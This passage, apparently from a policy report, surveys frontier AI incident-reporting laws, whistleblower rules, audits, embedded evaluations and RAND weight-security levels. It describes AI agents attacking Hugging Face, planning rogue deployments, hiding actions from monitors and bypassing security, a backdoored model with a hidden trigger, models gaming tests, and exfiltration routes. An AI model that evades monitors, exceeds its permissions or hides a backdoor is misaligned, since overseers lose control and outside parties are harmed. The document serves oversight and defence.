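The developer still has to decide whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The laws associate both unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control with catastrophe. The decision depends on whether this model could plausibly contribute to harm vastly greater than $40,000. If it got past strong defences, it may well be able to, but a developer that wants to avoid reporting could argue otherwise.

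If the answer is yes and staff already know all this on March 1, the reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, and California's is due on Tuesday, March 16. If staff discover the disguised traffic only after studying the records for a week, each deadline could fall a week later. A slow investigation can therefore postpone the deadlines, though New York and Illinois limit this by basing theirs on the facts the developer knows.

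In the EU, $40,000 of damage would probably not be serious harm to property. The break-in may still be a serious cybersecurity breach, which under the Code includes cyberattacks even when no one is injured. If the model read thousands of salary records, the developer should probably report to the AI Office by Saturday, March 6. The developer might not have to report if the model only reached an empty test server. It might also have to consider whether reading personal data broke laws that protect fundamental rights, but the deadline for that is later.

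The EU Act's exclusion for research models also makes it less clear whether the break-in must be reported. The duty to report is clearer for signatories of the Code, which also covers development, especially if the model is a new version of one already on sale. Even if signatories don't have to report the break-in, they may have to treat it as a near miss and review their framework.

None of the state laws requires the developer to tell the payroll company, although data-breach laws or a contract might. If the company finds out on its own, it can file a report through the public channel that each state must provide. The agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

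The Hugging Face attack raised much the same question under California's law, the only one of the three then in force. If the attack met the definition and OpenAI discovered this on July 20, when its staff traced the attack to OpenAI's agents, a report was due by August 4. Under a 72-hour rule, it would have been due on July 23, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure.

### Employees who know more than the documents

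Employees can check a developer's documents against what actually happened, rather than just comparing the documents with one another as outsiders do. California bars frontier developers from using a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk, and from retaliating against one who does. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone a report accuses.

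If a case reaches court, the employee has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees a good deal, because the company usually holds most of the records about why it fired someone.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who sees a falsified test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The listed recipients don't include journalists. A warning to a manager can qualify, and the warnings from the two OpenAI employees might have, but a general complaint that monitoring is weak might not show a "specific and substantial" danger.

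Illinois copied most of California's section but not its rule on the burden of proof, and amended its general Whistleblower Act to cover violations of the new law. Connecticut has concentrated on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Employees in New York have to rely on other laws for whistleblower protection.

The EU has a general directive on whistleblowers, but the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought it left gaps. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for anonymous reports about AI, with clear rules on disclosing trade secrets. Such rules matter because the evidence that a model is dangerous may be confidential, and an employee can't easily judge in advance whether a court would excuse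 them for disclosing it.

### What disclosure has produced so far

Disclosure was poor before these laws. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies on 100 indicators, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, training computation, and the use and effects of their models.

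Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. The index also measures openness in general rather than safety, so IBM's high score doesn't mean that its models are safer than those of companies in the middle of the ranking. Still, the index came out just before California's law took effect, so it gives a rough baseline for judging whether the law improves disclosure.

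*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023, using only what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. For securing model weights, 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so some of these companies may have had good security without disclosing it, but outsiders couldn't check whether they had kept their promise.

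When California's legislature passed SB 53, it similarly found that publishing a safety framework had become common practice among major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

Mandatory incident reports have so far given the public little information. California will publish anonymised, aggregated summaries each year starting in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. Only a few companies train potentially dangerous models, so a detailed description of an incident could easily identify the company involved, and the agencies may have to choose between useful detail and anonymity. Most of the public evidence about the incidents of 2026 comes from accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside investigators published voluntarily.

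Australia's government also learned only after a delay about the access to a Medicare portal in June 2026. The American state laws wouldn't reliably prevent such delays, because developers send most incident reports to state agencies. Those agencies may share the reports with certain other authorities, but no foreign government has a right to receive them. Requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their model enters, whether or not the incident meets a definition of catastrophe, would help both Australia's government and the payroll company.

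### Objections to disclosure, and some replies

**Dangerous details.** A report that explains how a model helped novices grow a virus could help other novices do the same. Publishing a software flaw before it is fixed exposes everyone who uses that software to attack. The usual response is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the conclusion and the general method, while regulators and selected experts get the details. California, for instance, limits access to internal-use reports to officials with a specific need to know. But a government archive of the most dangerous findings is an attractive target for spies, so agencies shouldn't collect details they have no plans to use.

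Tiered disclosure also requires government staff who can understand the confidential material. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Without enough expert staff, confidential reporting could mean that neither the public nor the regulator understands what a developer found.

A developer that has spent heavily on working out how to train a model has a fair claim to keep the method from competitors, but it also decides what counts as a trade secret. The state laws address this by requiring the developer to describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the unredacted original for five years.

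Explanations of redactions could be useful if they are specific. Readers learn what is missing and why from "We removed two prompts that still get past our biology filter," but they learn almost nothing from "commercially sensitive material." In California, the state doesn't automatically get an unredacted copy of the framework, so officials may see no more than the public does. The EU's approach is better on this point because the AI Office can check whether the redacted text needed protection. Illinois instead gives its auditors access to the unredacted text.

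**Vague promises.** If a company's framework contains only a promise of "appropriate safeguards", that promise is very hard to breach. If the company promises that two named officers will approve any release of a model that completes more than 50 hacking tasks, a missing signature is a clear breach. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises therefore gives them a reason to promise less. This seems to me the most serious of the four objections, because companies that try to be precise take on more legal risk than those that don't.

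Requiring minimum content would reduce this advantage. A regulator could require every framework to state its thresholds, the tests for each one, who makes the decision and which results would prevent a release. Companies could still choose weak thresholds, but readers could see that they were weak. Singer, Bateman and colleagues say that California will have to decide how detailed frameworks must be as it implements its law. New York may be able to go further, because its new office has rulemaking authority (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). However, detailed requirements can become outdated, and a company might keep running a useless test because its framework still requires it.

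When a company reveals that a new training method has produced a large jump in ability, competitors learn that the method is worth trying. They may also speed up if they learn that someone else is close to automating AI research. The risk of helping or spurring rivals is a weak reason to withhold a system card at release, because rivals can then test the model themselves, but it is a better reason to keep forecasts and reports on unreleased models confidential. Even for unreleased models, a developer can usually disclose that it found a dangerous ability and how it responded without explaining how it trained the model.

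## Who checks the developer: audits and outside evaluation

A developer can publish every document the law requires and still be wrong about its model or leave out embarrassing information. Readers can't tell from the documents, so someone with better access has to check. People use the word "audit" for at least four kinds of check, and a developer that passes one might fail the others.

### Four checks that people call audits

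Suppose a company's safety framework promises that a person will look at every alert from its monitoring system within an hour.

The company's **internal audit** team might find that nobody reads the alerts at night. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) describes such a team as the third of three "lines". The first line builds and sells products and manages their risks. The second, such as a compliance team, supports and challenges the first. The third stays out of daily operations and reports to the board of directors instead of the executives whose work it examines. Schuett accepts that senior managers can still capture the team, and that its value depends on individual auditors noticing bad practice.

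In an **outside evaluation**, people from another organisation test the model. They might find that it can disguise its actions so that no alert goes off. According to OpenAI, outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular ability, such as deception or hacking.

A **compliance audit** compares the company's conduct with its promises or with the law. If the company promised to review alerts within an hour, for example, the auditors might pull 100 alerts from the records and find nine that waited longer.

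In an **embedded assessment**, outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months. They might discover a problem that the framework never mentioned, such as training that rewarded the model for not setting off alerts.

| Check | Question | Access needed | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Does the company's risk management work? | Records, staff and the board | Anything to the public, unless the company publishes the findings |
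| Outside evaluation | What can this model do, or tend to do? | The model, ideally without its safeguards | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Compliance audit | Did the company do what it promised? | Logs, decision records and interviews | Whether the promises were good enough |
| Embedded assessment | What is happening inside that outsiders would miss? | Internal models, training data and staff | Anything outside the agreed scope |

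### How access limits the conclusion

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

- With **black-box** access, auditors can only send inputs to a model and study its outputs.
- **Grey-box** access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- **White-box** access covers the whole model, including its weights. Auditors can also fine-tune it.
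- **Outside-the-box** access covers how the developer built and uses the model, including training data, source code and internal test results.

Suppose someone has tampered with a model so that it writes insecure code whenever a request contains a certain string of eight lower-case letters. There are 26^8, or about 209 billion, such strings. An auditor with black-box access who tried a million of them at random would have a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding the trigger. An auditor with the weights could calculate how small changes to the input affect the output, and use this to search for the trigger. An auditor with the training data might come across the tampered examples. Neither method is certain to work, but both are far better than guessing.

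Black-box access also prevents auditors from testing the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter. And a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

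According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research argued that outsiders need training data to establish whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to shutdown.

An evaluator with too little access may have reason to worry even about a good result. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less undesirable behaviour, because those models might have learned to evade detection. METR thought ordinary testing before release could not rule this out.

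*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum needed for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice. Black-box tests also work on models of any design and avoid some of the risks of deeper access.

Auditors can prove that a danger exists with queries alone, because a single successful attack is enough. They need much deeper access to support a claim that a danger is absent, which is usually what a developer wants them to confirm.

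Giving auditors deeper access to a model increases the risk of leaks, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run any procedure on it without being able to copy its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for protecting both the developer's and the auditor's secrets, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

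### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much people can rely on an audit. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal information | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
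| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, training logs, decision records and interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; undisclosed training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools or involves several parties |
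| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Checks on the chips and unannounced inspections as well | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult in January 2026 and AAL-4 infeasible.

The big difference between AAL-2 and AAL-3 is that auditors at the first two levels look mainly for mistakes, while those at the upper two also try to catch a company that is lying. Suppose a company has done 20 training runs, one of which broke its rules, and the auditors examine five at random. They will miss the bad run 75 percent of the time, or every time if the company leaves it off the list. AAL-3 auditors would compare the computing done by the company's chips with the total for the declared runs, and ask about any large difference.

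Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because auditors who assess its main product correctly can still misjudge its overall risk. An audit of OpenAI's products, for example, could have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if developers adopted the scheme. These people also know better than most what evaluators have been unable to see. Their interest in its adoption is a reason to check the price estimates and the recommended levels, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between finding errors and finding lies.

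### What the laws require

Illinois' SB 315 requires developers to get an independent third-party audit every year, starting in 2028. It also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Because developers write their own safety frameworks, auditing them against those frameworks favours vague promises.

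California has started by regulating the auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for "independent verification organisations", which would check whether developers follow the law and their own safety procedures. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. AB 1405's definition of an audit could matter a good deal, because METR, according to Schuett, sees itself as a research organisation and not an auditor. In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

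California is regulating auditors before it requires developers to hire them. Illinois requires the audits, but there is no established profession to perform them yet, and the state's deadline may come before auditors are ready.

The EU's Code of Practice focuses more on evaluating the model than on checking compliance. Signatories must run their own tests for systemic risks and also have qualified, independent outsiders test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable model that has already been through the process. The second is for a developer that searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. That developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

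The first exception keeps scarce evaluators from spending their time on minor variants, and the second prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a harmless release. But the developer itself decides whether the first exception applies, and its claim that a new model is no more dangerous may be exactly what an outsider should test.

### Government evaluators

Government evaluators don't depend on developers for their income, and they can work with classified information, which is essential for studying nuclear risks. But they have mostly needed the developer's consent to evaluate its models.

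In six hours of expert testing on GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that would let users get round OpenAI's safeguards and reach the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final version. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the problem was fixed. It would help to have a simple rule that evaluators who find a serious fault before release get time to test the repair.

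The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the US AI Safety Institute, arranged for a private company, Scale AI, to help it design tests and run them for developers. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* explains that developers could choose whether to take part and whether to share the results with the institute. The arrangement saved the government from building its own testing facilities, but it also let developers keep bad results private. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American bodies with finding faults that developers fixed before release, so testing has been useful even without a power to demand access.

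New York is setting up its own evaluator, the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The center will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' safety frameworks for the state office that administers the RAISE Act, The Paypers reports. The framework reviews may have more effect at first, because developers must submit their frameworks, whereas a thorough evaluation requires access to unreleased models.

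### Embedded assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors, and a possible way for its Codex agents to bypass security restrictions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

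OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed. The pilot is strong evidence that outsiders with internal access find things that developers miss, even when only two people have three weeks to look. It also shows that little of what they find may reach anyone but the developer.

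In September, Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to bring in outside evaluators and promised them "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase.

| Assessor | Task and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Two reports, subject to redactions |
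| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader test of monitors if the two agree on its scope | Findings, subject to redactions |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | No public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to help OpenAI monitor and correct them | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

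OpenAI agreed to provide unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring records where an assessment needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is much more access than evaluators get when they test a finished model through an interface.

Apollo's terms limit its access to agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not because it is unfavourable. The same rule applies to redactions. OpenAI can still redact evidence that supports a conclusion, but Apollo may then tell readers how the redactions affect that conclusion.

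Stricter rules apply to what staff say. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, such as from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees with bad news about their managers are the least likely to accept that condition. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None has access to the company's internal Slack,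 where they could see what staff tell one another.

Zvi welcomes the four assessments but objects that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which may be the most important criticism of them. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

Three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three over how they shared information while working with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other staff from talking freely to assessors.

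OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and the company has a procedure for confirming what assessors learn informally. The programme may well support OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, as the company says, but Altman promised more than the Accord requires.

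Anthropic has gone further with one evaluator, METR. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a six-member METR team employee-like access. Apollo's team at OpenAI is the same size, so the main difference is in the terms.

METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the content. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits.

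These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the lowest tier, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Outside pressure may also have contributed to the more open terms. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

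A separate METR review of Anthropic, published on November 5, found that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had seen sensitive internal data and interviewed researchers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had complete independence and that he agreed with many of its conclusions. He accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, arguing that the details could help others accelerate.

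METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. One of Anthropic's danger thresholds is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A few days later, the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model had not reached that threshold. Zvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody could be confident of this after reading METR's report.

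Anthropic could argue that METR's estimate of 1.9 is below 2 and concerned a newer internal model. But the range extends well above 2, and the two models are fairly close in ability. METR could publish a number that cast doubt on the decision, but it could not make Anthropic reconsider.

### How far the comparison with financial auditors goes

Supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits. The Transparency Coalition points out that an accounting firm stakes its reputation on every set of accounts it approves, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. But the example also weakens the case for audits, since the threat of ruin didn't stop Andersen from approving those accounts.

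Companies generally pay their own financial auditors, so payment by the developer wouldn't make AI auditing unusual. The difference is that AI evaluators have fewer customers. A large accounting firm can afford to lose one client, but an evaluator with three equal contracts from frontier developers would lose a third of its income if one left. Even an evaluator that takes no money needs access, which the developer can decline to renew.

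Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture will test this principle. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the developers it evaluates.

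OpenAI and Anthropic also choose their own evaluators. They have chosen credible ones so far, but a developer that disliked a report could choose someone more agreeable next time. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms and disclosure of financial ties. At AAL-3, they would also require someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. For example, all large developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Developers would then have to trust auditors they hadn't chosen with confidential information, and the public body would need to know which auditors were competent.

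Liability is less settled for AI evaluators than for financial auditors, whom investors can sometimes sue for approving false accounts. An evaluator who reveals a trade secret can expect a legal claim from the developer, but it is much less clear who could sue an evaluator for missing a danger. Evaluators may therefore have a legal incentive to say too little. However, unlimited liability for a catastrophe would drive small non-profits out of the field. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. That practice would have to be established first.

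Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, but AI evaluators have no comparable rules for deciding whether a model is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both say there are no standards for embedded evaluation. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee AI auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

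For now, the comparison describes a goal. It holds best for compliance audits, because checking whether someone answered an alert within an hour is much like checking an invoice, and least well for judgments about whether a model is hiding its intentions.

#### Scarce expertise and capture

The same few organisations often evaluate different developers. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, which helps it compare them, but companies worry that evaluators might carry their secrets to a rival. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says they would have to read as many documents as an employee while designing their own tests, and would inevitably leave some areas unexamined.

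Efforts to prevent capture can worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators. The people best able to evaluate a frontier model have often worked for a developer or could earn more by joining one. A mandatory waiting period between working for a developer and working for an evaluator, in either order, would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also keep some of the most knowledgeable people out of evaluation. Developers can also try to buy an evaluator outright. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but regulators shouldn't have to rely on evaluators rejecting such offers.

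### Annual audits of models that last weeks

Suppose a company releases a new model every ten weeks. Auditors start work on the day of a release, investigate for twelve weeks and publish their report four weeks later. The report comes out six weeks after the company has replaced the model. If the next audit starts a year after the first one started, the company will have released five more models by then.

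This is a serious problem for evaluations of particular models but a smaller one for compliance audits. If nobody reads the alerts at night, for example, that is probably true regardless of which model triggers them. Illinois' yearly interval is therefore reasonable for auditing staffing, responsibilities and decision-making, as long as nobody treats the result as a certificate for the latest model.

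Brundage and colleagues recommend more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would examine management once or twice a year, do extra reviews after major events such as a training run or an incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. A finding would lapse when one of its assumptions stopped being true. For example, approval of the alert system might lapse if alerts tripled while the number of people reading them stayed the same.

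Serious incidents can happen between scheduled reviews, as one did in 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all cooperated with the review, could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" that run without human knowledge or permission. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months, and tentatively planned its next review for late 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before that review was due.

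## Securing the model against theft and against its own actions

Auditors visit a company at intervals, but a thief or a misaligned model can act at any time, so developers need continuous protection. It should keep attackers from obtaining the model's weights and the secrets of how the company trained it. It should also contain the model, which means preventing it from accessing computers, accounts and data that it has no permission to use.

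Some measures, such as keeping the model on a network with no outside connection, protect against both theft and the model's own actions. Others help with only one. Encrypting stored weights makes them harder to steal but doesn't restrain a model that is already running. A limit on how much data can leave a building would hinder someone copying terabytes of weights, but a model might need to send only a few lines of text to attack another company's server.

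### Why theft undoes the other rules

Refusals, monitoring and the power to withdraw a hosted model have no effect on a stolen copy. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, a thief who had the weights would need only the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would buy at least 150 million words of output. Training GPT-4, by comparison, had reportedly cost $78 million.

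A state that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, so fewer people could misuse it than after an open release. But the developer may not know that the copy exists, so governments may not know to prepare for its misuse.

Security has to be in place before a model becomes dangerous. Someone could copy a checkpoint weeks before tests reveal what the model can do. Tightening security after a bad test result may not remove an intruder who is already inside, because, according to RAND, the most skilled hacking groups mostly stay in a network undetected for years. Security work is also slow, so if a developer waits for a dangerous result before starting a year of improvements, it must either halt the model for that year or leave it exposed.

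### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover. They then defined five security levels (SLs), each by the attackers it should probably stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
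| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Very few people with access, software that hinders copying, attacks by an elite test team |
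| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can each run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that protect the weights while in use |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, supervised access for everyone |

RAND's security levels first treat employees as potential attackers at SL3. RAND calls employees one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. Such a company could have excellent protection against outsiders, but a disgruntled engineer could still steal its model weights.

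Attackers vary widely in ability. For example, RAND (2024) estimated in its press summary that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 percent chance. Both estimates assume that the victim has ordinary security.

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50 percent chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past all of them would be 25 percent with two layers, about 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. Ten attempts would raise these chances to 94, 48 and 4 percent. Real layers are rarely this independent, since one corrupt administrator might be able to open several.

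Limits on outgoing data slow theft because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in under four and a half hours over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second. If the hardware let out only one megabyte per second, copying would take 23 days, or more than six years if the thief used only 1 percent of the traffic to avoid detection.

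But a public service has to send out a lot of data. A billion replies a day at 2,000 bytes each also come to 2 terabytes, so a thief who hid stolen data in 1 percent of that traffic could take 2 terabytes in 100 days. This may be part of why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they were both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

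The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about how to defend against the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to as few as the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

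RAND defines each security level by the kind of attacker it should stop, so the measures needed for each level will change. Sella Nevo, one of the report's authors, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). A company that met the SL3 benchmark in 2024 and has changed nothing since might no longer stop a crime syndicate.

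### From benchmarks to standards

RAND intended its 2024 benchmarks as guidance, not as a compliance regime, but it has since made SL3 much more specific. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to address 31 highly feasible methods of attack. RAND designed the controls so a company could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months.

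Work on the fifth level, SL5, is less advanced. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

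The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and methods years ahead of public knowledge. It puts model development on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves", which run only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft even if everything else fails. The draft concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new security features in chips. Today's commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attack.

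The US government has started work on standards for data centers too. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is draft NIST guidance. It analyses threats and gaps and proposes basic recommendations, according to the law firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). A NIST (2026) workshop in July had sessions on the SL3 and SL5 standards.

Training secrets are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. Limiting outgoing data doesn't stop an engineer from sharing a formula they remember. The report identifies 44 methods of attack and proposes five security levels for these secrets as well.

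### How secure the leading companies are

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither company was "even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

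The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies slightly higher, at roughly SL3. The companies' own claims are more modest or less specific. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic admitted in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. An earlier review, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that Google DeepMind claimed SL2 and that xAI claimed to be secure against any "motivated non-state actor", a claim the reviewer considered very implausible.

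Nobody has published an independent audit of these companies against RAND's controls, so their exact security levels are uncertain. But none of these accounts places OpenAI or Anthropic at SL4, which means a leading state group could probably steal their weights if it tried hard enough. In May 2024, RAND judged that its most urgent measures, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, were feasible within a year. More than two years later, the best-known developers apparently still fall short of a level meant to stop criminals and insiders.

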